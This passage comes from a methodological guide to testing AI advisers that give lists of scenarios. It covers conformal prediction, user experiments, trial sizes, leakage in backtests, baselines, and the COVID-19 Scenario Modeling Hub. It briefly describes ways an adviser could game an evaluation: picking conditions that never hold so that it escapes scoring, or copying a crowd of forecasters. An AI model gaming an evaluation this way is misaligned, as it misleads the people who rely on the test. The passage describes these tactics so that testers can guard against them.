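A worst-case firm waits if it sees the import ban (F) on the list and builds if it doesn't. An adviser that adds the ban only to protect itself from blame therefore costs this firm 5.6 on average under the original probabilities. Adding the quota (E) only gives the firm more to read, because building pays just as much under a quota. The vague scenario "tensions continue in some form" includes a ban, so a careful reader would wait after reading it too.

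Leaving out a scenario can be just as expensive. If the ban had a probability of 20%, building would lose 2 on average, but the firm would still build if the list left out F. The firm can't tell from the list whether the adviser omitted a 4% risk or a 20% one.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, work out what a firm should do if it has a list, knows the chance of a miss and cares about its average result. Written in payoffs instead of losses, their formula for the worst average that an action could have is

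worst average = worst listed payoff − α × (worst listed payoff − worst unlisted payoff)

Here α is the highest chance that the outcome is missing from the list. The second term applies only if something unlisted is worse than everything listed. The firm picks the action with the highest result. Waiting always gives 2, and building gives the following:

| List | Chance of a miss | Worst listed payoff from building | Worst average from building | Best choice under the formula |
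|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 20% | 10 | −2 | wait |
| A to D | 10% | 10 | 4 | build |
| A to E | 4% | 10 | 7.6 | build |
| A to F | 0% | −50 | −50 | wait |

With the shortest list, the firm waits because the missing 20% could consist entirely of import bans. Once the list also includes free trade and the quota, the firm can safely build. Scenarios that look like padding can therefore be useful if they show that most of the missing 20% is harmless.

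The formula assumes that the miss rate holds for the specific question, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. The firm also has to know the worst unlisted payoff, so it must already have thought of the ban. Still, in tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical decisions, Wang and Dobriban's method made fewer critical mistakes than the worst-case rule, especially when misses did serious harm.

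### Guarantees for each action

Suppose a firm makes 100 decisions, waiting in 90 cases and building a plant in 10. If every decision to wait turns out as planned and all ten plants lose money, the floor has still held in 90% of cases. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the floor to hold at the chosen rate for each action separately.

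They show that lists meeting this stricter requirement always lead to decisions that meet it, but a firm that knew all the probabilities might do better than any such lists allow. The lists determine when the firm builds, and whether they meet the requirement depends on the cases in which it builds. A firm not bound by lists could choose to build only in the easiest cases, but with lists, borderline cases may force the adviser to give longer lists or the firm to wait.

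A tester can apply the idea without the mathematics by reporting coverage separately for questions where users built and questions where they waited. Misses will probably be concentrated among the decisions to build, because a firm that plans for the worst case will build if its list wrongly omits the ban.

### When the decision changes the outcome

In the example, the dispute ends the same way whatever the firm does. But many decisions affect their own outcomes, such as when a supplier lowers its price because a customer has postponed an order. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) handles this by using a separate list for each action. The firm then picks the action whose worst case is best.

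Zheng and Jin show that the list for the action the firm takes must have good coverage on the questions where the firm takes that action. Good coverage for each list over all questions isn't enough. Suppose the list for "build" would be right on 90 questions out of 100, but the firm builds on only 20 of them, and those 20 include all ten misses. The list is then right on only 50% of the questions where the firm relies on it. In simulations and on data from a real email-marketing experiment, Zheng and Jin's method maintained its guaranteed coverage and led to better results than existing methods.

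These lists are also harder to test, since a firm that builds never learns what would have happened if it had waited. The tester can check only the list for the action the firm chose, unless similar firms chose differently.

### What the advice is worth

It is unfair to score a decision by whether it turned out well, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* with the example of a doctor who examines a photograph of a skin condition. The doctor may be right to act on the most likely diagnosis, melanoma, even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Acting on melanoma may be right even when psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma is much worse than missing psoriasis.

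They instead measure information by how much it would improve an ideal decision-maker's expected result over that of the best single action for someone who knows only how often each outcome happens. A tester can make the same comparison using what actual users do.

Suppose three quarters of disputes are calm, with a 4% chance of a ban, and the rest are hostile, with a 20% chance. A firm that can't tell the two kinds apart does best by building every time, for an average of 5.2. Three advisers always list A to E and differ only in when they add the ban. Their client follows the worst-case rule.

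| When the adviser lists the ban | Coverage | What the firm does | Average payoff | Value of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 92% | always builds | 5.2 | 0 |
| Always | 100% | always waits | 2.0 | −3.2 |
| Only in hostile disputes | 97% | builds in calm disputes, waits in hostile ones | 6.2 | +1.0 |

The adviser with perfect coverage is worse than no adviser. The best adviser accepts a 4% risk that its scenarios miss the outcome in calm disputes.

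Bans are rare and cause large losses, so a tester who used only the actual payoffs would need about 590 disputes before the difference between the first and third advisers reached twice its standard error. If the tester instead invented the cases and set their probabilities, each decision would have a known expected payoff, and far fewer cases would be enough.

### What users can infer from a list

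The calculations above assume that the firm follows the worst-case rule consistently. Hullman and colleagues object that a list doesn't show which items are more credible, so nobody can say how someone who cares about average results should best use it. They describe several ways people might use one.

Readers who use the same list differently can make different decisions. Given A to F, a reader who plans for the worst case waits. A reader who treats the six scenarios as equally likely also waits, because the ban then has a 17% chance. If the adviser adds two more harmless scenarios, that chance falls to 12.5% and this second reader builds. Someone who already expects the tariff to stay the same, and only checks that A is on the list, may build with either list.

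Readers may also mistake a 90% coverage rate for the chance that this particular list is right. Hullman and colleagues add that an expert often has information that the model wasn't given. If an official has told the importer's manager that a ban is coming, neither the list nor its 90% rate reflects this. A test that gives users only the model's information will miss this benefit of having a person decide.

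### Experiments with people

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomized trial with 450 people and registered the design in advance. Participants identified objects in pictures that appeared for about a fifth of a second, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of names in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw conformal lists, which are shorter when the model is more certain. Both kinds of list had the same coverage, and participants knew what it was. The table gives the improvement in accuracy from conformal lists, in standard deviations:

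| Task | Compared with no help | Compared with lists of three | Accuracy of the model's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83% |
| Emotions | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Names | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91% |

Conformal lists helped people on all three tasks, but they helped most when they contained only one answer and so offered no alternatives. They had no consistent effect on speed. On the emotion and name tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than the people who had its lists. For example, people with conformal lists identified 59.1% of the emotions correctly, while the model alone identified 67.2%.

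In a follow-up with 50 new participants, Cresswell and colleagues padded the emotion lists from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77 without changing the target coverage. Accuracy fell to 56.9%. The drop is in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports a much larger study, in which 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers while sorting blurry pictures into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76% of the time and the model 85%. Some participants had to choose from the model's list of possible answers, while others could also pick "Other" and give an answer that wasn't on it. Those who had to choose from the list were more accurate at every competitive level of coverage. Those who could leave the list seldom found the right answer when it wasn't there,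 and more often got a question wrong even though the right answer was on the list.

Restricting people in this way can also harm them, because someone who would have been right on their own fails if the list omits the answer. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) used data from two studies with people and found a trade-off between limiting this harm and raising average accuracy. The restriction would be hard to defend for a firm planning ahead, because a manager may think of an outcome that the adviser has missed, whereas the picture study had only 16 possible answers and everyone knew them.

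The third experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), had mixed results. Its 600 participants each labeled 16 pictures, choosing from about 1,000 labels. They saw either no predictions, the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten with probabilities, or a conformal list without probabilities. On ordinary pictures, people with conformal lists were less accurate than those who saw the top answers with probabilities. On pictures the researchers had corrupted with blur, snow or frost, the conformal lists helped more, especially when short.

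This pattern fits the theory. Participants did better with the model's probabilities on ordinary pictures, where those probabilities were well calibrated, and better with a list on corrupted pictures, where the probabilities were unreliable. They were willing to pay about the same for every display, so a client's satisfaction is a poor guide to which kind of answer helps most.

All three experiments asked people to name something that already had a right answer, and none asked them to choose a plan. Two of Cresswell and colleagues' tasks used text, but people only had to classify it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) is closer to an adviser's work. In one of its studies, 303 people made choices in three written situations, one with no predictor, one with a human expert and one with an AI. That design tests how a predictor influences choices, not whether people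 choose better with several scenarios than with one. The experiments with people therefore support short lists whose length reflects the model's uncertainty, but they are only indirect evidence about scenarios.

### Detailed scenarios seem more likely

A list can also change how likely readers think an outcome is. An event can seem more likely when it is described in more detail, as in the earlier Taiwan Strait example, or when it is split into the different ways it could happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a theory of this second effect, known as unpacking, in 1994.

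In the build-or-wait example, unpacking could reverse the decision of a firm that cares about its average result. Suppose its manager thinks a ban has a 4% chance. The adviser then describes three ways it could happen (a security order, retaliation for a seized ship, and a vote in parliament) but gives no evidence that a ban is more likely than the manager thought. If each seems to have a 5% chance, the manager raises the estimate for a ban to 15%, which is above the 13% threshold, and the firm waits.

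Unpacking can also help, for example if the manager had dismissed a ban that had a 20% chance. A tester can measure the effect by giving some readers a one-line version of the scenario and others the detailed version, then asking both groups, before they decide, how likely a ban is. If the detail pushes their answers too high, the adviser could state one overall probability for the ban next to the three routes. The tester should then check whether readers use that number or still judge by how convincing the routes sound.

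## Running a trial before relying on the adviser

Before relying on an adviser, a firm can ask it questions like the ones the firm faces and compare the answers with what happens. The trial has six steps, and the firm should finish the first three before the outcome of any question is known.

1. Choose questions of the kinds the firm will really ask, in roughly the same proportions. Ready-made sets are often lopsided. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that about half the questions in one version of ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, concerned security and defense.
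2. Write down the matching rule, the deadline and the score. *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, a post from the forecasting platform Metaculus, recommends committing to a method beforehand. Otherwise the tester can pick whichever score favors the adviser they already like.
3. Collect all the answers on the same day and store them with the prompt and the exact model version. A refusal counts as an empty list. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, applies a similar rule. When a content filter cut off nine of one model's plans, the graders marked what they had received.
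4. At the deadline, have someone who hasn't seen the lists record each outcome from the agreed source. Automatic resolution needs checking, because Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for one search-based system.
5. Score the lists without knowing which adviser wrote them.
6. Compare the advisers with one another and with simple baselines, question by question.

### How many questions

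For a coverage rate p measured on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every test score. Measuring 90% coverage to within 3 points (1.96 standard errors) takes about 385 questions, and halving that margin takes four times as many.

The formula fails for small trials. If an adviser gets 27 hits on 30 questions, the formula gives a range of 79 to 101%, whereas an exact calculation gives 73 to 98%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

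Testing an adviser on rare outcomes takes far more data. An outcome with a 2% probability will occur about four times in 200 questions, though once or eight times wouldn't be surprising. Even an adviser that listed it all four times might list only 40% of such outcomes in the long run.

Linked questions count for less because one surprise can spoil many answers at once. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the usual one. A test like that needs nine times as many questions for the same precision. If groups of m questions have a correlation of ρ within each group, then

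effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the firm asks five questions about each dispute, and the correlation within each group of five is 0.5, 385 questions give only about as much information as 128 independent ones. The firm should therefore ask one question per dispute and cover more disputes.

The answers to all the questions in a trial can also depend on a single event. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster that assumes one side will win the next US election and bases all its other answers on that. It has about an even chance of an excellent score, so it is more likely than an honest forecaster to top a ranking. They recommend testing over several separate periods, with different starting dates as well as different deadlines.

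Testing two advisers on the same questions gives a more precise estimate of the gap between them, because both will tend to miss the hard ones. Suppose their coverage on 385 questions is 90% and 85%. The standard error of the gap would be 2.4 percentage points if each had answered different questions, but 1.7 if they answered the same questions and their hits had a correlation of 0.5.

Differences in the quality of probabilities are harder to detect. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Metaculus simulated contests between a perfect forecaster and weaker ones. According to *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post on testing forecasting bots, in about 92% of 100-question contests the perfect forecaster beat one whose probabilities were off by 12.5% on average. The post estimates that about 200 questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A standard two-sided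 test would probably need closer to 400.

When a trial compares many advisers, some may seem to differ significantly only by chance. For example, ten equally good advisers form 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs will seem to differ significantly. *evalci* (2026) is a software library that corrects for this and calculates how many questions a trial needs.

### Backtesting and leakage

A firm that can't wait a year can run a backtest by asking the model about past events it hasn't learned about. The results are available at once, but they mean little if later information has leaked into the test.

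The fact that a question is in the test can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who sees this question in a 2025 backtest can work out that the answer is no, because the tester already knows the result and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and 10% in another, had weaknesses like this. The tester should use only questions that would be settled by now whatever had happened. In the tariff example, if the tester collected only disputes that have ended, the adviser could infer that none of them dragged on.

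The model may also contain information from after its stated cut-off date. One version of GPT-4o gave its cut-off as October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that the cut-off was November, it correctly gave 15 November as the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. It is safer to treat the model's release date as the limit of its information, provided that nobody has since added newer facts to its instructions.

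Web search is probably the worst source of leaks. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one contained the answer. A model's Brier score improved from 0.24 with clean pages to 0.10 with badly leaking ones.

A frozen archive avoids this. Chandak and colleagues search monthly snapshots of news and use nothing from the last month before a question resolves. *Hindcast* (2026) gives models a fixed archive of Reddit posts and asks them about events listed on Polymarket, a betting site. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, so an adviser tested without search may look worse than it is.

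Testers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cut-off. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. It indicated leakage in four of five leading models, even though all the questions had resolved after the models' cut-offs. Training data legitimately contains more information about events soon after the cut-off than about later ones, which produces the same pattern as leakage. Equal scores before and after the cut-off don't prove that a test is free of leakage, either.

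Even a partial leak can badly distort the results. Suppose that, without the leak, a forecast would give an event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the Brier score is 0.64. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.16. In Zhang and Stadie's model, the distortion is largest when the outcome was a surprise and the training data covered it well. This is especially bad for testing scenarios, because a good list should be most valuable when the outcome is a surprise.

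Zhang and Stadie estimate leakage by looking for a sudden change in scores at a known cut-off, or by comparing the model with a similar one that is known to be clean. They found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5 but no significant leakage at the tested dates in five other models, though their tests could have missed small effects. A backtest is therefore useful for rejecting weak advisers and choosing prompts, but the firm should make its final choice using questions whose outcomes are not yet known.

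### Baselines and a scorecard

Comparing the adviser's list of scenarios with three baselines exposes most weak advisers. The first is the adviser's own best single forecast, which shows whether the rest of the list adds anything. The second is a generic list for that kind of question, such as "the tariff stays the same, falls or rises". The third is a deliberately padded list, which tests the scoring method. If the padded list scores highest, the firm should change the method before evaluating any adviser.

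No single score is enough to judge an adviser. In *MA-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves of sixteen models but ranked fifth in how much of the necessary planning it covered.

Suppose a firm tests advisers X and Y on 400 unrelated questions. The firm has named one possible disaster for each question, and eight of these disasters happen. The penalty for each scenario an adviser lists is 0.08.

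| | Adviser X | Adviser Y | Generic list | Padded list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 84% | 93% | 74% | 99% |
| Scenarios per list | 3.2 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Score after list cost | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Score of the first scenario alone | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 | – |
| Distinct outcomes per list | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| False-match rate | 22% | 46% | 55% | 90% |
| Average residual | 15% | 2% | – | – |
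| Disasters listed, out of 8 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 8 |

Y has better coverage than X but needs twice as many scenarios. With the penalty for list length included, Y scores lower than the generic list and barely higher than its own first scenario alone.

This is partly because more than two scenarios on Y's average list repeat another one. Merging the repeats would raise Y's score to about 0.60, level with X's after the same editing. Y's scenarios would still be vaguer, since they match 46% of the outcomes that didn't happen. Y also overstates how complete its lists are. It gives unlisted outcomes a total chance of only 2%, but they happen 7% of the time. X gives them 15%, which is close to the 16% of the time they happen.

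Y did better in the last row, but eight disasters are too few to establish that it lists them more reliably than X. X's true rate of listing them could be anywhere from 9 to 76%, and Y's from 47% to nearly 100%. The firm could reasonably choose X and require it to give a separate probability for each named disaster.

Disasters need their own row in the results because an average score can hide how badly an adviser predicts them. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% for every other question has a Brier score of 0.125. One that gives 5% for every rare event, but improves its score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, does better overall, at about 0.10.

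### Scenarios that depend on a condition

Some scenarios apply only under a condition, such as "if the tariff rises above 35%, two of our rivals will leave the market". If the tariff never rises that far, the tester can't tell whether the scenario was right and should count it as neither a hit nor a miss. The firm therefore needs many more questions, about 1,925 to get 385 usable results if the conditions hold one time in five.

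An adviser that chooses its own conditions can also avoid being tested by picking ones that will never hold. The firm should therefore write the conditions itself, or ask for the probability of each condition and score that too. This is easy with the logarithmic score because the penalties add. Suppose the adviser forecasts a 30% chance that the tariff rises above 35% and, if it does, a 60% chance that the rivals leave. If both happen, the penalties are −ln 0.3 and −ln 0.6, which add up to −ln 0.18, the penalty for a single forecast of 18% that both would happen. If the tariff doesn't rise above 35%, only the first forecast is scored, and the penalty is −ln 0.7.

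When scenarios depend on the firm's own action, the firm can test those for the alternative only if it faces many similar decisions and makes some of them at random. It can't do this with a single plant.

### How the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub did

The best worked example of testing conditional scenarios comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, usually combining high and low values of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant would spread. Four to nine teams then projected cases, hospitalizations and deaths under each scenario for the next 12 to 52 weeks.

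Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, first tested the scenarios' assumptions, then the projections. They had data on 19 of the uncertain factors, and for 14 of them the true value lay between the high and low assumptions for most of the period. But unanticipated new variants overturned the assumptions in 7 of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. Publication came about five weeks after the scenarios were final, which used up a good part of those 22 weeks.

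They then discarded the weeks after an unanticipated variant had taken over, and kept only the scenarios closest to what happened. That left 31% of all the combinations of scenario and week. On these, they checked how often the actual numbers fell inside the 95% ranges, which is another meaning of "coverage":

| | Combined projection | Typical single model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospitalizations | 80% | 42% |
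| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

The single models were badly overconfident even when their assumptions were roughly right. Combining them helped because the Hub averaged their probabilities, which kept their disagreements in the result. An importer could similarly pool several advisers' lists, though the combined list would be longer.

The combined projection had 39 to 58% less error than a baseline in which current levels continued. It did worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, but those used newer information for most of the period. The combined projection identified only 24% of the increases in cases, hospitalizations and deaths, which hospitals most needed to know about.

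Howerton and colleagues also expected the scenarios closest to reality to produce the best projections. They did in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so some projections were right for the wrong reasons. Choosing the closest scenarios afterward gives scenario projections an advantage over ordinary forecasts, which get only one attempt. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the models with corrected assumptions to separate bad assumptions from bad modeling. Rerunning an AI adviser takes little work, but the tester needs to use the original model and a frozen archive to keep later information from leaking in.

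The Hub produced nearly 1.8 million projections, but they all came from a few rounds in one pandemic, so they are much weaker evidence about the next pandemic than you would expect from so many.

### Questions that take years to resolve

A scenario about 2035 can't be scored in time to help anyone choose an adviser. Forethought suggests backtests, consistency checks and comparison with expert judgment as substitutes, but thinks none can fully distinguish real insight from a merely coherent story.

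Early signposts are the most direct substitute. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* gives the example of a forecast, made on 1 September, of 15,000 flu cases by the end of the year. If 10,000 people catch flu in September alone, the forecast is almost certainly too low. Few questions have such a natural halfway measure, and someone has to define it for each one.

The adviser can state what the firm should see within six months if each scenario is on course, and the firm can score those predictions. Each of these signposts needs to be much more likely in one scenario than in another. If new talks are 70% likely before a tariff cut and 60% likely when the tariff stays the same, seeing talks barely helps the firm judge which scenario is under way. Even a good signpost tests only the early part of a scenario.

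Another substitute is agreement with a crowd of human forecasters, which evaluators can measure immediately. But an adviser can get a perfect score by copying the crowd, and would lose points for noticing something the crowd missed.

Expert ratings are easy to collect, but they don't measure whether scenarios cover what could happen. Kozachek asked 42 experts whether scenarios came from people or from a model, and they usually guessed wrong. They mistook human-written scenarios for machine-written ones more often than they recognized them, and they mistook scenarios from GPT-3, which Kozachek had trained on human examples, for human ones. The machine-written scenarios were about a sentence long, so style offered few clues. The models also gave nearly the same hydrogen scenario for 2030, 2040 and 2050. An expert who reads one scenario at a time can't detect that repetition, however human each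 scenario sounds.

Experts can sometimes tell that a longer text was written by AI. Reviewers in *IdeaTaste* (2026) judged research proposals without knowing their source. They labeled AI-written proposals as AI in 86% of reviews and mislabeled human-written ones as AI in 39%. Hiding the source may therefore not prevent bias for or against AI.

High plausibility ratings don't help much either. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), workers gave AI-written scenarios about workplace risks an average of 4.0 out of 5 for plausibility, and a language model gave them 4.8. Their ratings differed more for originality, with 3.0 from the workers and 1.8 from the model. A firm can use experts to remove irrelevant scenarios and suggest missing ones, but the experts' ratings can't replace a coverage test.

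### Simulated worlds

A simulation can show how often each outcome would have happened, which a single real history can't. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) pause a simulated world, give a model a written report on it, and then run the world forward 1,000 times from that point with different random events each time. The share of runs in which an event happens is very close to its true probability.

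Lee and colleagues ask for probabilities and ranges, but their method would also work well for scenario lists. If the tariff dispute were simulated 1,000 times, the list "A, B or C" would match about 800 runs. The tester would then know the list's chance of success to within about 2.5 percentage points from a single question, whereas a real dispute would show only whether the list included the outcome. The tester would still need many different simulated worlds to judge the adviser.

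All 24 models in the study overestimated rare events in a city-building game, giving average probabilities of 5 to 30% to events that happened in 1.5% of runs. In a strategy game, the models' ranges that should have contained 90% of outcomes contained 22 to 77%. The researchers kept reasoning low or off where they could, so an adviser allowed to reason more might do better.

Some evidence suggests that these results carry over to real questions. The models set the upper parts of their ranges too low both in the strategy game and when forecasting historical measles outbreaks in the US. Their simulation scores correlated at 0.90 and 0.86 with two rankings of real-world forecasting, but at only 0.37 with a third. Much of this agreement may reflect the models' general ability.

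A simulation has only the events its programmers included, so it can't test whether an adviser's scenario list would contain an event nobody else had thought of, such as a quota.

They are better suited to testing scenarios that depend on an action, because the tester can run the same world with and without it. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this in the same strategy game, and also makes placebo changes that should have almost no effect. In the main setting, nine of eleven models predicted the size of an action's effect less accurately than if they had assumed no effect. They changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo as after a real change.

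A firm can run the placebo test without a simulation. It asks the adviser how the tariff dispute will affect its costs if it builds the plant, then asks the same question about a trivial action, such as repainting a warehouse. If the adviser's probabilities change as much for repainting the warehouse as for building the plant, the firm shouldn't use its scenarios to choose between actions.
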